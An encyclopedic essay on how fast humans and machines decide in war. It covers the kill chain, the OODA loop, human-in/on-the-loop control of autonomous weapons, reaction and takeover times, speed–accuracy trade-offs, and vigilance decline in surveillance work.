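# Human and Machine Decision Speed in War, and the Dangers of Removing Human Judgement

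## The military decision cycle and the human's place in it

Decision speed in war is how quickly armed forces get from seeing something to acting on it. People take from a fraction of a second to several hours to decide. A computer carries out a single operation in nanoseconds, and artificial intelligence (AI) now does in seconds or minutes some of the targeting and planning work that used to take a military staff hours. As a result, the time between receiving information and having to decide on it has shrunk, a change called decision compression. People disagree about how much someone who approves, supervises or merely starts an attack still contributes when everything around them runs at machine speed, and about whether an armed force does better with or without that person.

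### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The US Air Force counts six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list goes back to a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the service's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

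Suppose a drone's camera spots a long truck parked under some trees, and the truck may be carrying a ballistic missile. If the missile is a Scud, the type Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, the launcher fires about 10 minutes after it stops, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2001). The crew need that time to raise the missile and spin up its gyroscopes. The forces hunting the launcher therefore face an imposed deadline, a time limit that physical events set and no commander can extend.

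Nobody can say in advance how long finding a target will take. The truck may sit in the picture for an hour before an analyst or image-recognition software notices it, and then someone still has to work out what it is. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* says that ambiguous data lengthens the targeting decision, and an image of a truck under trees is highly ambiguous.

Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* describes fixing as working out the target's exact coordinates and tracking as monitoring its movement. Fixing has become quick. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) reports that American operators could by then match images from a Predator drone to coordinates in less than a minute. Tracking lasts until everyone else has finished their work, and if the target drives into a tunnel, they may have to start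 again.

Most of the judgement happens in the "target" step. People choose a weapon and something to launch it from, estimate the harm to bystanders, check the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and get approval from someone with authority. This can be very slow. In NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, more than a dozen countries voted on possible targets, and approval took an average of 14 days per target. Leaders had chosen this pace and could change it. The same magazine reported that the delay can fall to almost nothing when an aircraft is already at hand and its crew already has permission to strike.

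Someone also has to tell the pilot where to look. Major General Daniel Leaf, who had commanded a fighter wing in the Kosovo campaign, compared two training flights he took part in soon afterwards. In one, a controller talked British Harrier pilots onto the target landmark by landmark, and they needed about 10 minutes just to find it. In the other, F-16 pilots with a rudimentary data link arrived with the target's heading, distance, elevation and description, and found it in less than a minute. Two flights are only anecdotal evidence, but it is clear why pilots who already have the target's position would find it faster than pilots following spoken directions.

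The engagement comes next, and its speed is limited by physics. Leaf pointed out that if the aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argued that engagement becomes the most demanding part of the chain when forces have to shoot from far off, because of the time the weapon takes to reach its target. A cruise missile travelling at the speed of sound covers only about 400 kilometres in 20 minutes. After the strike, somebody has to look again and decide whether it worked.

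The human step attracts so much attention because it takes up a larger share of the delay when the other steps get faster. In this rough example, the officer who approves the strike takes two minutes, which is an invented figure, and the other times come from the cases above. One minute for coordinates, two for approval, ten to talk the pilot onto the truck and twenty of flight make 33 minutes. The launcher has fired and left long before then, and approval accounts for six per cent of the delay. With an armed drone already overhead, one minute for coordinates, two for approval and perhaps half a minute of missile flight make three and a half minutes. The same two minutes of approval are now more than half of the total.

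Published kill-chain times also need care because people start and stop the clock at different points. General John Jumper, who led the Air Force in the early 2000s, wanted to destroy emerging targets in "single-digit minutes". *From Sensor to Shooter* gives his aim as 10 minutes or less from a sensor's sighting to a shooter's lock-on, which excludes the weapon's flight and the assessment afterwards.

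Unlike the truck, most targets do not appear unexpectedly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, which normally plans attacks 72 to 96 hours ahead, from dynamic targeting, which handles unplanned targets on a much shorter timeline. Some planned missions wait on call. For example, staff may watch a building that becomes a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives, so the commander has made much of the decision before the event that triggers the attack. The doctrine also warns that when the work is fast, staff can get caught up in the daily rhythm and lose sight of the purpose, and execution can become "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

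### The OODA loop

The kill chain describes one side's work. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired from the Air Force in 1975 and then developed briefings based on military history, was interested in both sides. His OODA loop is a decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The drone crew observe a truck. They orient by fitting it into what they already know, such as whether launchers hide in this district or whether a decoy fooled them last week. Then they decide and act. Meanwhile, the launcher crew go through their own loop. They hear an engine overhead, guess what it is, and choose between firing early and driving off.

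In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the published edition of his 1987 slides, Boyd (2018) recommends working at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's loop. If one side changes the situation before the other has finished reacting to the last change, the slower side keeps acting on an outdated picture and eventually falls into confusion. Boyd calls for both compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's. For example, a decoy truck that delays the drone crew by eight minutes helps the launcher crew as much as acting eight minutes faster would.

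Grant Hammond, who edited the volume, explains that Boyd's idea of rapidity includes knowing when to slow down, so people lose a good deal when they reduce the scheme to "be faster", as they often do. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) argues that orientation is the centre of the scheme because it shapes what people notice, decide and do. Johnson also reports critics' objections that the loop is too simple, puts too much weight on speed and is of little use outside air combat, for instance in managing a nuclear crisis. He replies that Boyd offered an analogy for how commanders adapt and never meant it as a tested theory. That seems fair, but it means that citing the OODA loop cannot settle an argument about human control. Johnson also claims that AI cannot reliably take over orientation, but he made that judgement in 2022, and the technology has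 advanced a long way since.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort systems by where the person stands in this cycle. A system with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves, so the drone holds its missile until the officer says yes. A system with a human on the loop attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the attack goes ahead if the officer does nothing. A system with a human out of the loop attacks without anyone being able to step in during the engagement. For example, a commander might send a small explosive drone with no radio link back to search a valley and dive on anything that looks like a launcher.

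An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The term therefore covers both systems with a human on the loop and systems with a human out of the loop. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the most commonly cited wording of this definition to US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, and adds that autonomy comes in degrees. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person, so at least formally, it always has a human in the loop.

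An officer can have formal authority over a strike without the time or information to judge it. For example, software might scan 400 vehicles, flag a truck as a probable launcher, estimate the number of civilians nearby, select a missile and give an officer 20 seconds to approve the strike. She has full authority to refuse, but she has not seen the other 399 vehicles, does not know why the software selected this one, and has no time to find out. She may lack what psychologists call situational awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what happens next. If she approves the strike, the decision is legally hers, but it is hard to say what she contributed to it.

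E-International Relations (2022), an online journal, makes the point that a decision is the output of a process, so people can give up control well before they formally choose. This does not require AI. American officers already draw up decision points, moments in an operation when they expect the commander to choose, and list the courses of action beforehand. Software that judges when such a moment has arrived, or writes the list, shapes the outcome even though the commander makes every choice. Hepworth and colleagues extend the point to software that recommends nothing, since a program that only assembles a picture of the battlefield still influences whoever looks at it. They also note that the same is true of every piece of information a person receives, so influence alone cannot be the test of whether human judgement is absent.

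How the officer treats the software's advice matters as much as how long she has to decide. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. If the truck is really a water tanker and she approves the strike because the software labelled it a launcher, it is reasonable to suspect automation bias. But one bad outcome does not prove it, since a person who sensibly trusts a system that is right 99 times in 100 will still be wrong the one time the system is. If the truck is a launcher and she dismisses the alert because she distrusts computers, the launcher fires its missile. Telling operators to trust the machine more, or less, only replaces one error with the other unless they can tell good advice from bad.

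An article from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that users question systems less as the systems prove quick and consistent, until they may give the machine's reasoning as much weight as independent human analysis, or more. It also argues that human authority shifts from the moment of attack to earlier decisions by the people who design, program and authorise the system, which makes it harder to say who was responsible for the result.

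### How speed became an aim

E-International Relations dates American interest in computers that help commanders decide to the 1960s at the latest, and describes a 1980s Pentagon programme to build AI for managing battles. Boyd's vocabulary spread in the same decades. By the Gulf War, commanders and television anchors were crediting victory to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle". But in that war Iraqi crews could fire their Scuds and leave before American pilots reached them, and that failure led to Jumper's demand for single-digit minutes. Discussion at this stage was mostly about radios, data links and approval procedures, and few people proposed removing the human. Leaf wanted machines to pass administrative data among themselves to free the human in the loop for more important things.

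In March 2016, a stronger idea appeared in Chinese military writing. Chen Hanghui, of an army command college in Nanjing, predicted a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind. At that point, the brain "must relinquish most decision-making to highly intelligent machines" (English version quoted in Bariiev, 2025, *The Singularity Warfare*). *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) brought the idea to Western readers. Kania explained that people would move from being in the loop to being on it, and would remain as planners, administrators and commanders while machines did most of the fighting. She linked the mood of the time to the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in spring 2016. Chinese strategists held seminars on what the victory meant for command.

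Kania thought a consensus within the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was unlikely, and that its habits could lead it either to embrace or to resist giving machines authority. Senior officers who distrust their subordinates might welcome a machine that lets them bypass lower ranks, but they might also refuse to give a machine authority they will not give a colonel.

The official line since then has been cautious about AI in command and enthusiastic about nearly every other use of it. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched the PLA's newspaper and found that articles asserting the human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. That 3.4-fold increase only slightly outpaced the growth in articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled over the same years. Keyword counts from an official newspaper show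 what the PLA is willing to print, but not what its officers believe or what its engineers are building. In April 2026, the same newspaper cited that year's war in Iran as a turning point and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*.

American writers have made claims much like Chen's. *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (Allen and Husain, 2019) uses "hyperwar" for conflict that AI and autonomous systems would bring on at a speed nobody can fully foresee. An INSS publication states without qualification that the tempo of interaction across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum exceeds the limits of unaided human cognition. Most of these assertions about where war is going come without measurements. It still matters that they appear on both sides of the Pacific, because each military reads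 the other's predictions and plans against them.

### Two worries

One worry is that requiring a human decision makes a force too slow to survive. If the enemy's machines can observe, decide and shoot while an officer is still reading her screen, her side loses the exchange before she can respond. Big Think's *Hyperwar* gives the example of swarms of AI-driven drones that overload the minds of human defenders. If the method worked, other militaries might have to copy it to survive, even if they objected to it. How serious this worry is depends partly on how much of the delay comes from human approval. Approval took up little of the 33-minute strike on the truck but caused most of the delay in the three-and-a-half-minute one. It also depends on whether commanders could make their judgements earlier, as they do for on-call missions, so that a person still decides without slowing the response.

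The other worry is that removing the human step, or reducing it to a click, causes errors and escalation that nobody can stop. A program that mistakes a tanker for a launcher repeats the mistake on every drone that carries it, whereas a person makes it once. If the other side's systems respond just as fast, a false alarm could become a battle before anyone in either capital has heard about it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre compared this with the flash crashes that trading programs have caused in financial markets, and concluded that "a flash war would be downright disastrous", a line reprinted by CNAS (2018), the think tank where he worked. How serious this danger is depends on whether a person would have caught the error in the time available, and on whether fast systems do in practice set each other off.

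Kania wrote in 2017 that a human fully in the loop will become a liability in some settings, while automation could be highly risky or escalatory in others, so militaries will have to work out which missions fall into each group. This is hardest when both concerns apply to the same weapon, such as an interceptor that has seconds to fire at a radar track that might be an airliner.

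## How long people and machines take to decide

Whether an officer can stop an interceptor from firing at an airliner depends partly on how much she can work out in the seconds she has. She can press a button about a fifth of a second after a light comes on, but identifying a radar track takes her far longer. A computer is faster than she is, by a much larger margin on some of these tasks than on others.

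### Reacting and recognising

Simple reaction time is the delay between one expected signal and one prepared response. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a button whenever a black-and-white bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their reaction time averaged 231 milliseconds, or 213 without the delays of the monitor and mouse. Detecting the image took about 131 milliseconds of that, and moving the finger took the rest. Reaction time increased by about half a millisecond per year of age, so a 60-year-old colonel is about 20 milliseconds slower than a 20-year-old recruit, a difference that hardly matters for any decision either will make.

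When several signals are possible, people also have to choose a response. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick tested this with ten lamps, each matched to a telegraph key for one finger. Lamps lit one at a time at random, and the participant pressed the matching key. The result became Hick's law, which *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) gives as T = a + bH. T is the reaction time, a and b are measured constants, and H is the uncertainty in bits, which equals log₂ n for n equally likely signals. In Hick's experiment b was about 200 milliseconds per bit, so each doubling of the options added about 0.2 seconds. Going from two lamps to eight would add about 0.4 seconds.

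Practice can remove most of this delay. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two months of training cut the added time from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit, and another in which, after more than 75,000 trials, people responded to 1,023 possible signals almost as fast as to 31. A good match between signal and response also helps. When people rested their fingers on vibrators and pressed whichever one buzzed, the number of options made practically no difference to their speed. A well-drilled crew with a sensible console therefore need not lose much time to the number of buttons. But these tasks are very simple, and it is unclear whether the law holds for decisions that require much more thought.

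Recognising a thing is harder than reacting to it. Nautilus' *The Pleasure and Pain of Speed* gives the neuroscientist Christof Koch's estimate that recognising an image takes a quarter of a second on average, but only 150 milliseconds for someone who knows what to look for. Expertise also speeds up recognition. In 1984 the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma showed eight people a chessboard holding only a white king and one black piece, and timed how quickly they could tell whether the king was in check. The one grandmaster among them needed about a third of the beginners' time. *Checking Chess Checks with Chunks* (Smith, Gobet and Lane, 2009) reproduced the experiment with a computer model of human perception. The most skilled version of the model took 606 milliseconds, close to the 650 or so that writers often quote for a grandmaster.

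One grandmaster and a nearly empty board are weak evidence for any exact figure, but the explanation is more useful. In the model, a skilled player matches the position to a stored pattern that includes the answer, while a beginner has to imagine moving the pieces. World-class players can do something similar with a full board. *Intuition in chess* tested their judgement after five seconds, less time than it takes to count two dozen pieces at a normal speaking rate. An experienced radar operator may recognise a familiar attack just as quickly, but stored patterns help little in a situation that nobody has met before, and they could do harm if the new situation looks like an old one.

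### Taking back control

An officer who supervises a weapon needs situational awareness. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains that this takes time because each of its three levels builds on the one before. She must first perceive that a track is at 6,000 metres and climbing, then understand that this fits an airliner that has just taken off rather than an attack, and finally project that it will pass well to the south of her. If she is still reading the altitude when the system requires an answer, she has not reached the second level.

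ARI, an American advocacy group, notes that research on how long people take to decide when using weapons is limited, and it uses drivers of automated cars as a close civilian comparison. Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Takeover time runs from that signal until the driver starts driving manually. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of takeover studies, points out that a car must allow at least this long for the driver to take over safely.

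The averages are fairly consistent, but individual drivers vary so much that a system designed around the average driver would leave slow ones without enough time. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* found a mean response time of 3.98 seconds, with a range of 1.10 to 16.30 seconds and no significant difference between men and women. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car, about seven seconds in total. In one case, regaining control alone took 21.2 seconds.

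*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which some drivers braked but could do nothing further to prevent a collision. For a human on the loop, the equivalent of braking might be enough, because stopping a mistaken attack on a truck requires no further skill. But an officer who stops an interceptor then has to deal with whatever it was going to shoot down.

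A human's ability to take over is also of little use if the warning comes too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations their software could not handle. One car's takeover warning came 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. Drivers need about 2.7 seconds on average just to react to such a warning, so almost nobody could have used it, even though both cars formally had a human supervisor.

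ARI concludes from the driving research that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that extra time keeps helping until about seven. It proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, with exceptions for defence against incoming munitions. The driving studies support the claim that one second is too short, but they are weaker evidence that five is enough. A driver can see the road and knows roughly what to do with a car, whereas an officer may have to judge from a few symbols whether a truck is a launcher. The officer has training that ordinary drivers lack, which should help, but the driving studies can't show how much.

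### Ten bits a second

People are also slow in that they act on very little of the information that reaches them. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so ten bits can identify one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Neith recounts in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* how the two neuroscientists, who ran no new experiments, searched through a century of studies, popular articles and Guinness World Records for tasks with a measurable rate.

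They work out how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter to the task. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. How hard the typist hits the keys does not count, because the text comes out the same. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to choosing among roughly 1,000 strings of letters each second.

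The typist may be limited by finger speed. To check, Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, which separates looking from moving. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits a second.

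Ten bits a second is a rough figure. The same survey lists about 5 for choice-reaction experiments, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at 3 to 4 bits a second. The rate may not be constant either. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that when people follow a moving target by hand, the rate rises with the difficulty of the task.

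The figure of a billion bits a second is roughly the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye, but circuits in the retina compress the signal before it leaves the eye. Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report an estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs, and consider such figures accurate to about a factor of ten. By these optic nerve figures, people act on one bit in a million or in ten million, instead of one in a hundred million.

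Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He still found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Meister accepts that the survey covers mostly conscious activity and says he knows of no proven case of much faster unconscious processing. The two may partly be discussing different things, since Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure counts high-level choices, such as which face of the cube to turn, and leaves out the muscle control that carries them out. The objection therefore matters much less for an officer approving a strike, which is a conscious choice, than for a pilot flying a jet by hand.

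She also has to make these choices one at a time. When two tasks compete, people reliably have to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. If ten radar tracks each need a decision within 20 seconds, she has two seconds per track, which is less time than a driver needs to grab the wheel. Software can help by showing her only the most dangerous track, but that leaves the choice of which nine to ignore to the software.

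### Trading accuracy for speed

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes. The drift-diffusion model describes this tradeoff for choices between two options. Suppose an operator must decide whether a flickering blip is a missile or a bird. Each glimpse gives her evidence for one answer or the other, which she adds to a running total that starts at zero. The total moves towards the correct answer at an average rate v, but random noise of size s also pushes it up and down. She answers "missile" when the total reaches +a and "bird" when it reaches −a.

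If the blip is a missile, her chance of answering correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−2av/s²))

and her mean decision time is

(a/v) tanh(av/s²).

If v = 0.5, s = 1 and a = 2, she decides in 3.05 seconds on average and is right 88 per cent of the time. If her commander presses her to hurry and she lowers a to 1, she decides in 0.92 seconds on average and is right 73 per cent of the time. This cuts her average time by about 70 per cent but more than doubles her error rate. Being more careful brings smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. Raising a to 3 makes her right 95 per cent of the time, but she needs 5.43 seconds on average.

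Better evidence eases the trade-off between speed and accuracy. If a sharper sensor doubles v to 1 and she keeps a at 1, she is right 88 per cent of the time after 0.76 seconds, a quarter of the time she previously needed for the same accuracy. Decision aids could in principle speed people up without making them careless, provided they improve the evidence rather than just hurry the person.

Hick's law also fits this account. Usher, Olami and McClelland modelled a choice among many options as a race between running totals of evidence. With more totals, noise is more likely to put a wrong one in front, so people must wait for more evidence to stay equally accurate. The evidence required, and therefore the decision time, grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. A later model in *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* gives the same logarithmic pattern.

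The model applies to simple choices with a right answer and a steady supply of fresh evidence, not to legal or strategic judgement. Deciding whether a strike would do excessive harm to civilians means weighing competing considerations, which a running total of evidence does not measure. Waiting also does not always bring new evidence, since one blurred photograph of a truck looks the same after an hour. With a good decoy, waiting can reduce accuracy because the evidence points the wrong way and v is negative. The operator who sets a at 2 is then right only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for her hastier colleague.

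*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* found that people playing repeated strategic games made poorer decisions when they took longer. The extra time may not have caused the poorer decisions, because people probably spend longer on problems that confuse them. Measuring the effect of time pressure alone requires an experiment that keeps the problem the same and changes only the time allowed.

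*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) used a program that imitates how people play chess, including when they are short of time. On 183,426 positions from games in which the human players were in time trouble, the program blundered about as often as they had. When the researchers set the program's clock to show ample time on the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent. This suggests that the players' blunders were due partly to haste and not only to the difficulty of the positions, though the evidence is indirect because no human replayed them.

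*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* found that elite experts still deliberate with less than a minute available. Strong chess players also decide where to spend their time, typically rushing through familiar openings and slowing down in the middle of the game. A commander could divide her time in the same way, as long as the system lets her spend longer on a doubtful case.

### Why nanoseconds mislead

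Comparing human reaction time with a processor's clock cycle is nearly useless, because a cycle is only one small step in a calculation. A 3-gigahertz processor completes a cycle in about 0.33 nanoseconds, and a simple human reaction takes over 600 million times as long. But ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2015, needs roughly four billion multiply-and-add steps to label a picture. At one step per cycle, that would take more than a second, longer than the grandmaster needs to spot a check. Graphics chips do it in a few milliseconds because they carry out thousands of steps at once.

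Language models are slower still because they produce an answer piece by piece. If a model generates 100 word fragments a second, an answer of 400 fragments takes four seconds. If it first generates 20,000 fragments of intermediate reasoning, the answer takes more than three minutes. A full plan may need many such answers, plus checks against maps, fuel and weapons. However, software in US Air Force trials has drafted plans in well under a minute.

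| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle at 3 GHz | 0.33 nanoseconds | Arithmetic |
| Labelling an image on a graphics chip | A few milliseconds | Typical for an older classifier |
| Simple reaction | 0.21 seconds | Woods and colleagues |
| Spotting a check, top skill | About 0.6 seconds | Model by Smith and colleagues |
| Short answer from a language model | 4 seconds | 400 fragments at 100 a second |
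| Regaining control of an automated car | About 7 seconds | *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* |
| Long reasoning by a language model | Over 3 minutes | 20,000 fragments at 100 a second |
| Planning a deliberate air attack | 72 to 96 hours ahead | US Air Force doctrine |

Machines are millions of times faster than people at the top of this table, but further down their times overlap. A human staff may still take days over work that software finishes in minutes. The staff spend some of that time waiting for reconnaissance, consulting allies and getting permission, which a faster computer would not speed up.

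Sensors and networks add delays of their own. A radar antenna that turns once every four seconds can detect each aircraft only once per turn, and a 3-gigahertz processor goes through 12 billion cycles in that time. A message sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and come down, slightly longer than a simple human reaction. Cutting a computer's decision time from a millisecond to a microsecond makes no useful difference to either delay. Financial markets are an exception because the whole cycle is electronic. Trading chips can act in 740 nanoseconds, and *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) describes a regime in which people can no longer intervene in real time.

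In war, the time available to decide usually depends on how fast a weapon flies. If a ship detects an incoming missile 25 kilometres away, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 25 seconds at 1,000 metres a second.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar and software take 10 seconds to establish what they are tracking, and the ship must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away with an interceptor that flies at 1,000 metres a second. These three figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The slower missile reaches the 5-kilometre line after about 67 seconds. Tracking takes 10 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 5, so the officer has about 52 seconds to decide. The faster missile reaches the line after 20 seconds, which leaves her 5. It flies a little over three times as fast, but her time to decide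 shrinks about tenfold because the tracking and interceptor delays stay the same.

An operator with 52 seconds has time to look at the track, ask a colleague and check for airliners, but driving studies suggest that in five seconds she might only just understand what she is looking at.

A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres at 200 metres a second arrives in half a second. A tank commander staring straight at the launcher could press a button in time, but that would leave only about 0.3 seconds for everything else, including the interceptor's flight. Systems such as Trophy, which shoots down rockets and missiles aimed at vehicles, respond in milliseconds. The commander can't usefully approve each shot, so she has to decide earlier, when she switches the system on with infantry or civilians nearby.

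### Imposed deadlines and chosen pace

The missile and the grenade create imposed deadlines, as the Scud launcher did. A chosen pace is a speed of decision that commanders set and could slow down. NATO's 14-day approvals over Kosovo are one example, and a rule that officers approve each target within 20 seconds would be another. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the officer took another minute. The deadline is imposed if the missile would hit the ship in that time, and the pace is chosen if the officer could strike the same warehouse a minute later with the same result.

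Commanders can have some influence even over imposed deadlines if they act beforehand. An aircraft that spots the missile at 100 kilometres gives the ship 333 seconds against the slower type and 100 against the faster one. Keeping the ship further from the coast may also help. Once the missile is in the air, the officer has only the time those decisions left her, so a review of a bad shot should examine them as well as what she did in her few seconds.

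A pace set by headquarters can make an officer feel as rushed as an incoming missile would. If headquarters wants her to approve 80 strikes in an eight-hour shift, she has six minutes for each. But unlike with a missile, headquarters could give her more time by adding officers or ordering fewer strikes.

Moving targets fall between the two. The truck under the trees may drive off at any time. If it is about to launch a missile, the deadline is as real as the ship's. If it is only carrying supplies, the commander may lose an opportunity by waiting, and she must decide whether that opportunity is worth a greater risk of killing the wrong people. She may argue that the enemy will win if her side always waits. That may be true, but it is a prediction about the enemy, and her staff cannot calculate it from distance and speed as they could a missile's arrival time.

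## Fatigue in surveillance and supply work

Surveillance consists largely of hours in which nothing happens, and supply work goes on through the night. Even a rested person's attention declines within a single watch, and lack of sleep worsens the decline over days. An analyst who has watched an empty road since midnight may not notice a truck when it appears, however quickly she could have identified it.

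### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators watched for faint blips on long flights over the Bay of Biscay and missed more of them as the flight went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to care.

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white surface, one step a second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements.

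People become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993), a US National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then more gradually. In later experiments the fall was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Very demanding tasks can bring it on within five minutes. Cutting a watch from four hours to two may therefore achieve less than it seems to, because most of either watch comes after the steep part of the fall.

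A break helped much more. Participants who rested for half an hour after their first half hour recovered completely. Others watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply when the call came. Mackworth also gave some participants a second display with an aircraft that entered a "danger zone" and told them to expect more signals there, but this had no effect.

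In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the effect of the call to the interruption rather than the encouragement. The call did both, so it can't show which one mattered, but the failure of the danger-zone warning supports their interpretation. An officer who tells her night shift to stay alert is therefore probably not improving its performance.

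### Does it happen in real work?

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement arises largely because laboratory experimenters make people watch something they don't care about. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reply that researchers have found similar declines in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. But they also report a study of mammogram reading, where a miss could be fatal, in which sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall with time. They add that the familiar pattern of a steep decline followed by a plateau describes groups, and that individuals often don't follow it.

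Results from complicated tasks are mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment with three displays in which detection began to fall from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed a fair number of signals throughout. A steady detection rate may therefore mean only that the operator was never very good at the task.

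In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people follow a target in a driving simulator while responding to other targets on the screen. Over about 12 minutes, some measures of performance declined and others did not, depending partly on how fast the targets came. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to judge columns of three-digit readings, which is more like watching fuel levels or engine temperatures than the clock test is. Lapses of attention became more common, but people also estimated the readings more precisely, which partly offset the lapses.

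Fewer measurements come from people at work. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, tested 38 air traffic controllers before and after their shifts. Physical signs of arousal fell, but the group's reaction times did not get significantly worse. The controllers may have been coping, or the short test at the end of the shift may have made them more alert.

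In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013), people supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average they were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only one per cent lower, because he checked back regularly. Looking away did little harm as long as he looked back before anything important happened, but this would be a poor strategy for an operator with 20 seconds to stop an attack.

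*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) describes naval operators who search sonar images of the sea floor for threats such as mines, and who commonly go through an entire set of data without finding any.

### Why attention falls

According to overload theories, performance declines because watching for something rare is hard work and uses up mental resources that take time to recover. This explains why harder tasks often produce a steeper decline and why sleep loss makes it worse, but nobody has clearly identified the resource. Glucose is a candidate, but some experiments found that low blood sugar did not impair sustained attention.

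Other theories attribute the decline to underload, where the task is so dull that arousal falls or the mind wanders. In support of this, people sometimes do better when the task is more varied. Stimulants also help. Klein and Feltmate describe jumping spiders whose responses declined over time much as those of humans did, and caffeine reduced the decline.

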